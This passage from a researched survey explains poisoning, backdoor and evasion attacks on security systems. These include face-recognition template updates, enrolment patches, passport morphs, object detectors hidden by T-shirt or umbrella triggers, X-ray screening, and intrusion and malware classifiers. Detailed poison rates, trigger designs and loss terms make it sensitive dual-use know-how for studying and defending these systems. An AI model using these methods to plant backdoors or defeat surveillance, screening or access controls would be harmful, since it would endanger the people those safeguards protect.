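| Average with more weight on recent ones | 6% to 12% | 55% to 86% | 95% to 100% |
| Nearest stored embedding | 38% to 61% | 93% to 98% | 95% to 100% |
| Learned boundary around the stored embeddings | 6% to 9% | 35% to 54% | 81% to 94% |

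The system rejected the victims hardly more often than before, because it kept their old embeddings. In earlier research that Lovisotto and colleagues cite, the system discarded the old embeddings, and after five false samples it rejected the victim more than 40% of the time. A victim rejected that often would probably enrol again, which would erase the attacker's progress.

These success rates assume that the attacker has a copy of the extractor. When the researchers computed the glasses with a different extractor, between 5% and 30% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts, with an average of around 15%. In most of the failures, the system never accepted the attacker in any of the glasses. The researchers also added the glasses to existing photos by computer. The attack needs fine control over the embedding, which would be harder with a printed frame in changing light, so real success rates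 would probably be lower.

The researchers' proposed defence checks the direction of each update. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the user's average embedding and two consecutive new ones, the system calculates

cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

False updates all move towards the attacker's face, so the cosine between them is high. Genuine updates vary more, although a new beard or a habit of wearing sunglasses also moves a face in a consistent direction. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the false updates with 1.13 million genuine ones. With the threshold set so that the check misjudged false and genuine updates at equal rates, it got 5.4% to 7.9% wrong, depending on the extractor, and up to 14.6% when the genuine user wore glasses. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's photos without glasses.

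A check that needs two updates cannot stop an attack that succeeds with one, as many attacks on the nearest-embedding method did. The test sequences also contained only the attacker's samples. A phone's owner may unlock it dozens of times between an attacker's visits, and the genuine updates would separate the false ones. A simpler protection is to ask for a PIN before each update, as Microsoft's login system, Windows Hello, did at the time of the study.

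### Enrolling in disguise

The insider attack in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* corrupts the stored reference from the start. Anyone who wears a copy of the insider's pattern can then pass as the insider, as with an all-to-one backdoor, but the extractor has not been poisoned.

The attack works because extractors distinguish people by a small part of the face. In the researchers' tests, covering the eyes or nose in photos of different people made the embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. Their printed patch therefore covers the area around the eyes, hiding the features that would tell two wearers apart and giving both the same new ones.

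Controlling the reference face makes the attack much more successful. The researchers also computed an evasion patch meant to match any wearer to the insider's ordinary photo. On one extractor they had not used to design the patches, the evasion patch succeeded 0.2% of the time and the enrolled patch 97.8%.

In a physical test, five volunteers enrolled with a patch and five others wore printed copies, which gave 25 pairs. The attack succeeded for between 2 and 24 of the 25 pairs on each of five commercial face recognition services. The researchers also tried three devices with built-in antispoofing and let each attacker adjust the patch up to three times. The devices accepted 5, 13 and 25 of the 25 pairs. (The paper gives the middle result as 42%, but 13 out of 25 is 52%.) When the attackers added an ordinary face mask, which all three devices are supposed to tolerate, every attempt succeeded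 because the mask hid most of the remaining differences between the wearer and the insider. Ten volunteers are too few for precise rates, but the results show that some commercial antispoofing accepts a printed patch.

The researchers tried retraining an extractor to tell people apart despite such patterns. The similarity between wearers fell at first, but ordinary accuracy soon collapsed. Supervising enrolment is easier, since a patch across the eyes is hard to miss. However, users in the researchers' survey said they were rarely supervised when they enrolled, and many systems let people upload a photo from home.

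### Passport photos that blend two faces

A morph is a photo that blends two people's faces into what looks like an ordinary portrait. If a passport office accepts it, both people can use the genuine passport it issues. Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide for passport and border agencies, that people with little skill can make morphs using free phone apps.

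An uncorrupted matcher accepts both people because it has to tolerate some difference between a photo and a face. Suppose the embeddings of Anna and Boris are at right angles and the morph's embedding is exactly halfway between them. Its cosine with each is cos 45°, or about 0.71, well above a similarity threshold of 0.3. A real morph mixes pictures rather than embeddings, so its embedding won't be exactly halfway, but it can be well off the midpoint and still match both people.

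Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* summarises results for five leading developers that Mei Ngan of NIST showed at a workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, the developers' matchers had become much better at recognising people in ordinary photos but only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all.

Border officers are not a reliable safeguard either. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained observers in one study accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended photos as a match for the fraudster. Warning people about morphs beforehand improved this by only 10%, and other research found that officers did no better than the public. Fraudsters can also choose partners of the same sex and a similar age and appearance, which makes the blend more convincing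 to both people and machines.

Criminals already sell such passports. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* describes a scheme in which an Albanian traveller buys a Slovenian passport with a photo that blends the traveller's face with the passport owner's, along with an itinerary to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2022) cites a Slovenian police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in twelve months. In 2018, German activists obtained a genuine passport with a photo that blended the face of one of their members with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

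Nobody knows how common face morphing is. European border inspectors have found more than 1,000 cases, according to Science Norway. But when the EU project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies, about half had never found a case and the others had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Both figures could be right if a few airports account for most of the cases. Staff had found most of the survey's cases by eye, so better morphs may have gone uncounted.

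### How well software detects blended photos

A passport office usually has only the suspect photo, so its software has to look for traces of editing, such as unnatural skin texture or odd shapes around the iris. When NIST tested such detectors in 2020, they generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* by Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020). NIST reported that by August 2025 the best detectors caught up to 100% at the same false alarm rate, but only if their developers had trained them on morphs made with the same program as the test images. With an unfamiliar program, the detection rate could fall well below 40%.

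A fraudster can choose a new morphing program, and image generators keep adding options. Morphs from diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators, lack some of the visible flaws of older methods. Printing and scanning a photo also destroys evidence of morphing. In the 2020 tests, the most successful detector missed far more morphs after they were printed and scanned, while most of the others labelled nearly every scanned photo a morph.

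At a border gate, software can compare a live photo of the traveller with the stored photo and look for a suspiciously partial match. This method depends less on how the fraudster made the morph. In 2025, NIST put the detection rate of the best comparison software at 72% to 90%. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading system that would catch roughly 72% of morphs, with one false alarm per hundred genuine photos.

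Even that error rate would be hard to manage at a busy airport. Suppose a million travellers pass through the gates and 100 of them carry a blended photo. The software would catch about 72 of those and stop about 10,000 honest travellers, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. NIST's continuing test, *FATE MORPH*, ranks detectors at a stricter rate of 3 false alarms per thousand, which would still stop about 3,000 honest travellers. Ngan suggests running the software in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

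If the passport also stores fingerprints, investigators can then check those, since staff usually collect them in person. When someone renews a passport, the office can search its archive with the new photo. A genuine photo should bring up the applicant's old ones with very high similarity scores, while a morph tends to produce lower scores and may bring up two different people.

Ngan and Grother consider it more effective to keep morphs out by taking the photo in front of trusted staff. Germany has partly adopted this approach. Since 1 May 2025, its offices have refused paper photos and accepted only those they take themselves or receive digitally from a photographer, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Current topics of Federal Ministry of the Interior*. The German Federal Government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* names morphing as a reason for the change.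 But Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* warns that the rule does not solve the problem completely, because a dishonest photographer could still submit a morph and passports with older photos remain valid for years. The objection is sound, though Fraunhofer develops detection software and so has an interest in raising it.

### Access to the database

An intruder who can write to the gallery does not need glasses or a blended photo. In June 2024, the security company Kaspersky (2024) announced 24 vulnerabilities in a ZKTeco door terminal that recognises faces and accepts QR codes. An attacker could add a user to the terminal's database and then walk in as that user. Other flaws exposed the stored biometric data or gave remote control of the device. One of them let an attacker upload photos and replace the terminal's programs, according to Nassar-Smith (2024)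 in *Kaspersky Researchers Flag Numerous Security Vulnerabilities in ZKTeco Access Control Systems*.

None of these flaws involved the face recognition model. The terminal would match the added face correctly, and the log would show an ordinary entry by an enrolled user. To detect the added face, someone would have to compare the list of enrolled users with the list of people who should have access.

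Kaspersky informed the manufacturer before publishing, but ZKTeco had released no patches by 13 June 2024, two days after the announcement. Even when a patch exists, some owners may not realise they need it, because distributors sell the terminal under several other names. Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal* reports that the terminal's users include nuclear power plants.

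Windows Hello for Business, the business version of Microsoft's login system, had a similar weakness in 2025. When the system recognises a user's face, it unlocks a cryptographic key on the computer that proves the user's identity to the company network. Researchers at the German security company ERNW found that someone with administrator rights on a computer could alter the database that links each user to a stored face, as Notebookcheck reports. The attacker could then unlock a colleague's account with their own face. ERNW did most of the work in a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, according to the company's own report, Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025).

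Two of the researchers, Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald, presented another attack at the Black Hat conference that August. According to TechSpot, it also tampers with the stored templates instead of fooling the camera. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reports that it could make a computer accept any face or fingerprint.

The finding is serious even though the attacker must already have administrator rights on the computer, because the attacker gains the identity of another person, who may have access to far more of the company's network. Encrypting the templates offers little protection if an administrator can make the computer decrypt them. Microsoft's remedy is a stricter mode called Enhanced Sign-in Security, but not every device supports it, according to Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business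 Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access*. Computers without it remained exposed after the researchers published.

### People who alter their own photos

Some companies build their galleries from photos on the web, without asking the people in them, and let police forces or private customers search the galleries for a face. Fawkes and LowKey are free tools for corrupting such a gallery. Fawkes was released in July 2020 with a promise of "strong protection" against unauthorised face recognition, and had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. LowKey followed in January 2021 as a website.

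Both tools make small changes to the pixels of a photo before its owner posts it. People still recognise the face, but an extractor gives the photo an embedding far from the person's real one. The company stores this false embedding under the right name. When a security camera later films the person's unaltered face, the search finds somebody else. Researchers usually class this as data poisoning because a company could also train a model on the photos. More often, the company would use an extractor that is already trained, and the altered photos would corrupt only the gallery.

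In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. For 20 of the celebrities, one at a time, they altered all of the person's gallery photos and searched with unaltered photos of the same person. On an older extractor, the tools made the search fail 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without protection.

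The researchers' main objection is that users have to act first. They must alter a photo before they post it, and they can't change the company's copy afterwards. The company can pick its extractor later and run it on everything it has collected. A tool therefore has to fool future extractors as well as current ones, for as long as the person's face stays recognisable.

Both tools failed this test within about a year. The original Fawkes had a substantial effect only on the extractor its developers designed it to fool. A new version in April 2021 raised the error rate to 100% on its own target extractor and worked on several others, but it failed on MagFace, which researchers had published a month earlier. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on an extractor that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

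A company in a hurry can also train an extractor to resist the tools. Anyone can use them, so the company can alter photos of other people and train the extractor to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. After this training, the search failed no more often for protected users than for anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that found altered photos with 99.8% precision and missed 0.2% of them. A company could use it to discard those photos, and the police could use it to find people trying to hide.

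Users cannot repair the damage by switching to a better tool. When half of a person's photos were altered with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate of the recognition model that the new version targets fell from 100% to 6%. The search needs only one useful photo of someone, so even a single unaltered picture greatly weakens the protection, and many people had such pictures online before these tools existed.

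The experiments made the company's task easier in some ways, because the photos came from a tidy collection and only one person at a time used the tool. But a search counted as a failure whenever the top result was wrong, even though police officers who receive a list of 50 candidates might still find the person further down.

By 2026, photos altered with the first version of Fawkes had to fool extractors developed over the previous six years. The 2021 experiments cannot show how well LowKey works against a particular company's current extractor, and LowKey's users cannot test this without access to that extractor. A newer tool could target current models, but it too might stop working when the models changed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret random alterations, different for each user, might prevent a company from training its extractor to resist a tool. Nobody had designed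 such a method in 2021, and it would still have to fool later extractors. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who want to stay out of these galleries need legislation rather than software.

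## Poisoning of detectors for people, weapons and baggage

A corrupted face matcher may fail to recognise a wanted man, but the system still detects that a person is there. If an attacker corrupts the object detector instead, the system may not detect him, so it raises no alarm and has no face to check. Researchers have made a detector miss a person this way using an ordinary T-shirt, but they disagree about how easily an attacker could do it by digitally editing training images.

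### What a missing box teaches a detector

Because a detector has to find objects as well as name them, a backdoor can make it miss an object, mislabel it or report one that isn't there. Missing a rifle or labelling it an umbrella would help someone carry the weapon past a camera. An attacker could also use false detections to send guards to empty corridors until they stop responding.

To decide whether a predicted box has found an object, testers compare it with a hand-drawn one:

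IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

The experiments below count an object as found if the detector's box and the true box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 10,000 pixels and together cover 30,000. The IoU is 0.33, so the person counts as missed. Some "disappearances" may therefore be badly placed boxes, which would still set off an alarm that responds to any person in view.

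To cause a disappearance through the training data, the attacker leaves out a box. Suppose a training photo shows Anna in a grey jumper and Boris in a blue T-shirt, and only Anna has a box. During training, the detector proposes many candidate boxes and gives each a score s between 0 and 1 for "person". In a simplified form, the loss for each candidate is

−log s if it matches a hand-drawn box, and −log(1 − s) if it matches none

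A candidate with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the training loss if it is around Anna, but 2.30 if it is around Boris, because the training program treats him as background. Training reduces that loss by lowering the scores of candidates that contain a blue T-shirt. The boxes around everyone else keep the detector good at finding people in other clothes.

Hiding a person from a detector is harder than getting them mislabelled because the detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each person, and all of them must score below the cut-off. If each of 20 boxes had an independent 95% chance of scoring below it, all 20 would do so only 36% of the time. In practice the scores rise and fall together, so the chance would be higher.

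### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the first large physical test, reported in *Dangerous Cloak*, with a blue cartoon-bear T-shirt bought for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions, took about 500 frames from the videos, and drew boxes around everyone except the person in blue. These frames made up about 3% of the training set. The researchers retrained existing detectors on this set, then used a phone to film other people in the shirt.

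The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the person in the blue shirt. YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet are popular detectors that find and label objects in a single step.

| Scene | Distance from camera | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 2 or 3 people | 1 to 2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
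| Camera moving around the person | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open space outdoors | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Entrance to an underground car park | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court, more than 10 people | 1 to 10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

In two more videos, shot in a crowded canteen where the bystanders did not know about the experiment, all three detectors missed the wearer in every frame. The backdoor barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images. YOLOv3's average precision was 86.14% with the backdoor and 86.19% without it.

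The shirt did not work when the bear was out of sight. In one video, people walked away from the camera and the detectors found everyone. Ma and colleagues excluded that video from the averages. They apparently excluded such frames from other videos too, since the attack has a 100% success rate against CenterNet in a clip where the wearer turns full circle. An intruder would need a print on both sides of the shirt or a camera that only films people from the front.

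The test was smaller than its more than 11,000 frames make it look, because the clips lasted only 6 to 22 seconds at 60 frames per second and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The researchers had also added 50 training images with poor light and longer distances to improve the attack in difficult scenes. Without these images, the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer fell from 97.9% to 85.9% on average, and from 100% to 58.2% in one of the basketball videos. An attacker who doesn't know what the site looks like would probably get results closer to the lower figures.

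Even so, the shirt worked much better than clothing designed for evasion. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which shirts and boards with specially computed patterns hid people from an unpoisoned detector in 17% to 64% of cases. The comparison is rough because those tests used different footage and an older detector.

The same poisoned data mostly failed on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first picks out regions that might contain an object and then labels them. Its average miss rate for the blue shirt was 14.3%, and the rate exceeded 12% in only two videos. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the first step is trained. For each photo, the training program typically uses only 256 candidate regions and picks the background ones at random, so it rarely picks the person without a box. When the researchers changed the program to include that person as background more often, and added a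 term to the loss, the miss rate rose to 94%. These changes require control of the training program, which a dishonest training company would have but a labeller would not.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining by a new owner. Ma and colleagues retrained the backdoored CenterNet model on clean images to detect two more kinds of object, elephants and stop signs. The shirt's success rate fell from 99.0% to 78.5%.

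### Photos that change when the computer shrinks them

A client who checks the labels might notice a person without a box. *TransCAB* (2022) describes how to evade this check by exploiting image resizing. Training programs shrink large photos to a standard size, and each pixel in the small version depends on only some of the pixels in the original. An attacker can adjust those pixels so that the picture shows something different after shrinking. The client sees a photo of a bicycle and a passer-by, each with a correct box, but the smaller version that reaches the detector also contains someone in the blue T-shirt, with no box.

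The *TransCAB* experiments used the same kind of shirt and reached success rates above 90% in various real scenes with a poison rate of 0.14%. Images prepared for one detector also worked on another. The attacker has to know the size and method the client uses to shrink the images, but most people keep the default settings. The client can detect the poisoning by inspecting the images after resizing instead of before.

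### The dispute over edited pictures

Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on photos of people actually wearing the shirt. Pasting a picture of the trigger into existing photos would be far easier. In face recognition, Wenger and colleagues found that this works about as well as photographing the real object. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same is true of detectors, using videos of traffic signs and vehicles filmed from moving cars and drones. In these tests, the usual method of editing the trigger into training images did not produce effective attacks in the real world.

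Doan and colleagues developed another attack method, MORPHING, which they report was remarkably successful with physical triggers, even when the labels in the training data were correct. In their published demonstrations, detectors miss stop signs and mistake give-way signs for 110 km/h signs and cars for motorcycles.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between edited and real triggers in *BadDet+*. They trained detectors on photos of traffic signs, some with a small blue square edited on, then tested the detectors on more edited photos and on Doan and colleagues' photos of signs with a real blue square. The table gives the share of signs that disappeared from the detectors' output when the square was in the same position as in training. "Boxes removed" is the simplest data poisoning, in which the attacker adds the square and deletes the sign's box. BadDet+, the researchers'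 own method, also changes the training program.

| Detector | Boxes removed: edited | Boxes removed: real | MORPHING: edited | MORPHING: real | BadDet+: edited | BadDet+: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 54.4% | 50.7% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

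The first two columns largely support Doan and colleagues' warning. Removing boxes had almost no effect on Faster R-CNN, and on FCOS and YOLOv5 it lost about half its effect or more when the trigger was real. DINO is an important exception, because the simplest attack still erased 70% of the real signs. MORPHING performed poorly compared with its inventors' claims, but Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it to erase any kind of sign, so they did not repeat the original experiment.

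BadDet+ adds a penalty to the loss for every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object and still carries the object's true label:

penalty = −log[1 − σ(z − τ)], where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the detector's raw score for the true label and τ is a limit that the attacker sets. The penalty is about 5 when the score is 5 above the limit, and less than 0.01 when it is 5 below. Training therefore pushes the true label's score well under the limit, and the detector either misses the object or gives it the label the attacker wants. The method used a poison rate of 50% and reduced average precision on ordinary images by 1 to 6 points, which a client who knew what score to expect might notice. Even with this much control, the success rate was 13 to 34 points lower with real triggers than with edited ones.

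Dunnett and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier studies measured mislabelling. They counted an attack as successful if the detector gave the object the wrong label, but a detector can draw two boxes around one object, with different labels. A gun detector that reported both "umbrella" and "gun" would still raise the alarm. On real signs, Faster R-CNN trained on poisoned data gave the attacker's label 94% of the time and also the correct label 99% of the time. With BadDet+, the correct label remained on 27% of the signs.

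On YOLOv5, however, poisoning the data without changing the training program worked better than BadDet+. It produced the wrong label on 82% of real signs and left the correct one on 22%, compared with 68% and 31% for BadDet+. Dunnett and colleagues still call data poisoning unreliable, because its success depends on the type of detector and because it needed a poison rate above 50% in their mislabelling tests. A bribed labeller could hardly alter half of a large dataset unnoticed.

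### Triggers that move around the picture

Edited triggers fail in part because they always look the same. An attacker usually pastes the same picture at the same size in the same place, while a real object can appear anywhere and at any angle. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) partly addresses this problem with a trigger that scales with the object it is attached to. It also trains the detector on deliberately difficult noise, and reports that the attack worked in real scenes.

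Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured how much the trigger's position matters. They used DETR, a detector that relates all parts of an image to one another, and first trained it with a trigger fixed in the top left corner. The detector missed objects of a chosen kind 99.6% of the time when the trigger was in that corner, but only 9.7% of the time on average when the researchers moved it across the picture. They then photographed a mug from many angles and pasted the photos into training images at random sizes and positions. With the mug as the trigger, the detector missed the objects 99.8% of the time in the corner and 99.4% on average across the picture. Placed almost anywhere in the picture, the mug could also make the detector report objects that weren't there.

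The mug covered 50 by 50 pixels of a 640 by 640 picture, about 0.6% of its area. With a mug of 70 by 70 pixels, the average rate of disappearances of the chosen kind fell to 91.5%.

These results show that a varied set of pictures can solve the problem of position, but they don't settle the dispute with Doan and colleagues. Liu and colleagues pasted photos of the mug into the test images too, so they didn't test whether the attack works under the room's own light, with a hand around the mug's handle or in a blurred camera image. The attacker also controls the whole training process and alters 70% of the images to cause disappearances. Someone who publishes a finished model could do this, but not someone who can only slip a few pictures into a dataset.

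### Umbrellas as triggers

An attacker can avoid differences between edited and real triggers by using something already in the training photos. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead. A program searched the boxes in COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes, for pairs in which the top of the person's box lay within the height of the umbrella's box and both sides of the person's box lay within its width. It found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 images, or 1.5% of the training set. The researchers then either deleted the person's box or relabelled the person as a stop sign, without changing any pixels.

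The researchers trained YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv8 on this data with the normal training program and filmed nine test videos on a phone. In six videos, the person held the umbrella steadily overhead while the light, angle and distance varied, up to 17 metres from the camera. The person went undetected in 98.8% to 99.7% of frames on average, depending on the detector. In the other three, the umbrella moved around and the researchers swapped the people and umbrellas, and the average was between 95% and 96%.

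This attack needs much less access than BadDet+ or *DETOUR*. A labelling company could carry it out without changing the photos or the training program. It also required far fewer poisoned images. In tests with the stop-sign version, the success rate levelled off once the poison rate passed 0.9%, or roughly 1,060 images.

Innocent people carry umbrellas too, so a street camera with the poisoned detector will fail to detect them when it rains, and the operator may well notice. The attack also activated when the umbrella was in the wrong position, in less than 4% of such frames on average but in 11% of them in one video with YOLOv8. An attacker could choose a rarer combination of objects, but the training set might then contain too few examples, and an attacker who only changes labels cannot add more.

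*Phantom* also uses interactions between objects as triggers. It targets the step where a detector discards duplicate boxes, and reports that objects can appear, disappear, move or change labels, including in physical tests.

In physical tests, poisoned data alone worked well on one-step detectors when the training photos showed the real trigger, a T-shirt or an umbrella. When the trigger was edited into the photos instead, success depended heavily on the type of detector, and the more reliable methods required the attacker to control the training program. A security company that lets strangers contribute photos or labels is therefore at greater risk than Doan and colleagues' result for edited photos might suggest.

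### Baggage scanners

None of these experiments used X-ray images. A baggage scanner would probably be easier to attack than a camera in some ways and harder in others. Bags pass through at a fixed distance and room lighting has no effect, so the attacker avoids two of the main difficulties with cameras. But a printed pattern barely shows up in an X-ray image. The trigger would have to be an object with a recognisable shape and density, such as a metal tag, and other things in the bag could overlap it.

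Edited triggers may also be more realistic in X-ray images than in photographs. If a bag lets through 60% of the X-rays at some point and a tag lets through 50%, together they let through about 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so an attacker could add the tag to a stored scan by multiplying the two images. This rule is approximate because real scanners use X-rays of many energies, and the detector would still need to recognise the tag at different angles.

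The closest physical evidence comes from evasion attacks, which fool a detector without poisoning its training data. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed small metal objects that make a detector miss prohibited items in luggage. They optimised the objects' shape instead of a coloured pattern because X-ray images show little surface texture. They used a similar detector to compute the shapes, then 3D-printed the objects. They also searched for the positions in the bag where the objects would most disrupt detection. The attack worked in digital tests and on bags in a commercial X-ray scanner.

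*X-Adv* tested uncorrupted detectors, so its results don't measure how well poisoning would work. They show that an object in a bag can affect a detector when imaged by a real scanner, which any physical trigger would also have to do. In both kinds of attack, the weapon remains visible in the X-ray image, so a screener can still find it by examining the whole image but may miss it by looking only at the regions the software marks.

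Attackers can mislead baggage screeners even when no machine learning is involved. Many X-ray machines have a training feature called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into scans of real bags to keep staff alert. In 2014, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle of the security company Qualys examined a second-hand Rapiscan baggage scanner and found weaknesses in the software that controls this feature. They warned that someone with access could use the feature to cover a real weapon with an image of harmless contents. The manufacturer and the US Transportation Security Administration disputed that this could happen at American airports.

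A clean detector might not help against such an attack. If the software altered the image before the detector received it, both the detector and the screener would get an image of a harmless bag. If the software altered it afterwards, the detector could still mark the weapon, and the screener would see a warning box around what looked like clothes.

### Gun detectors and unusual behaviour

Some schools and public buildings use detectors that search camera footage for guns. These systems can fail without an attacker, as they did at two American schools in 2025. In January, cameras at Antioch High School in Nashville did not detect the gun of a student who killed a classmate, because the weapon was too far from the cameras. In October, a system at Kenwood High School near Baltimore flagged a teenager's crisp packet as a gun. Reviewers cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this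 and called for help, and police handcuffed the boy at gunpoint.

Individual incidents do not show how often a system misses guns, because that calculation requires knowing how many guns passed the cameras. In practice, this means staging a test. A school could ask someone to carry a replica past its cameras at different distances. This would reveal poor camera positions like those in Nashville, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the person wore or carried the trigger. The experiments with T-shirts and umbrellas suggest a risk that suppliers of gun detectors should consider, although they concerned much larger objects. A pistol may cover only a few pixels, and the detector may already miss it so often that a few more misses would go unnoticed.

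Video anomaly detectors need no pictures of guns. In a common design, the model learns from footage of ordinary days to predict or reconstruct each frame. It then compares the real frame x with its reconstruction x̂:

anomaly score = ‖x − x̂‖²

The score is low for scenes that resemble the training footage and high for unfamiliar ones, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The training footage has no labels for an attacker to change, but anyone who appears in it helps define what is normal. If someone climbs over the same fence every evening during training, the model may learn to reconstruct that too, and a later intruder could climb over it without raising the score.

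An attacker can poison a model this way without access to a computer if the operator trains it on footage from its own site. The attacker must know when training takes place and avoid the guards until then. Operators can make this harder by choosing footage from different weeks and having someone review the unusual parts before training. The reviewer must still recognise a daily trespasser, which is easy at a fence but harder in a busy station, where someone who leaves a bag beside the same bench each morning could pass for a commuter.

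## Poisoning of intrusion and malware detectors

Intrusion and malware detectors learn partly from traffic and files that criminals produce. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, pointed out that attackers usually can't access a company's training database but can leave malware where online collections and honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks) will pick it up.

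Detectors also have to be retrained on fresh data to keep up with new vulnerabilities, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison that data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CVE programme, which keeps a public list of software vulnerabilities, added a record 48,185 entries in 2025.

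Checking malware labels is expensive because it takes expert analysts, whereas almost anyone can tell whether a photo shows a person in a blue T-shirt, as Severi (2024) notes in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*. Security companies therefore usually take labels from other tools, as *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes. A company needs tens or hundreds of millions of files and gets many of them from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. The platform runs dozens of antivirus engines on each upload, and the company uses their verdicts as labels.

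### Backdoors in traffic classifiers

Many intrusion detectors analyze flows, which are summaries of single connections that include timing, such as the gaps between packets. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested how few altered flows it takes to plant a backdoor in such a detector. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 measurements per flow. The trigger, a changed value in one or two measurements, mostly of timing, made the network label attacks as harmless.

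The table gives the results for brute-force attacks, which guess passwords. The second column shows how many poisoned flows each poison rate would mean in a training set of ten million flows. The last column shows what remained of the backdoor after the researchers switched off the neurons most involved in it and trained the network further on clean data.

| Poison rate | Flows in ten million | Attack success rate | After repair |
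|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 200 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 100% | 1% |

The study's headline poisoning rate is 0.001%, or 100 flows in ten million. That rate is too low to be much use for brute-force attacks, because guessing a password usually takes many flows and the detector would still flag 72% of them. Even if each flow had a 79% chance of evading detection, ten independent flows would all get through only about 9% of the time. Other attacks were easier to hide. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the best timing triggers came close to the maximum success rate at the lowest poisoning rates. In the tests that altered two measurements at once, accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at about 97%.

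The counts in the table are valid only if the same share would work in a dataset of a different size, which Spelter and colleagues did not test. They also used only one dataset and one type of model.

A bigger problem is that an attacker may be unable to send such traffic. The researchers changed measurements in a finished dataset, but in a real flow the measurements depend on each other. If 100 packets take 10 seconds, the rate is 10 packets per second, and a sender cannot raise it to 50 without changing the number of packets or the duration. Someone who edits a shared dataset can ignore these dependencies during training, but the later attack has to consist of real packets. Timing triggers are the most plausible in this respect, since a sender can pause between packets.

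The attacker may not need a backdoor. In one poisoned model, 20 other measurements needed a smaller change than the trigger did to make the model classify roughly 80% of attacks as harmless. Spelter and colleagues found that clean models are often very sensitive to such changes too, so some of these weaknesses probably don't come from poisoning.

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies a more restricted attacker, who can only send additional traffic and has no influence on the labels. The detectors summarise one computer's connections over 30 seconds, for example by the total number of bytes and the longest duration. An extra connection can raise a total or a maximum but never lower it. The researchers therefore looked for trigger values that malware could reach by sending more traffic. They then took a short run of real connections that produced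 those values and added it to harmless 30-second windows in the training data.

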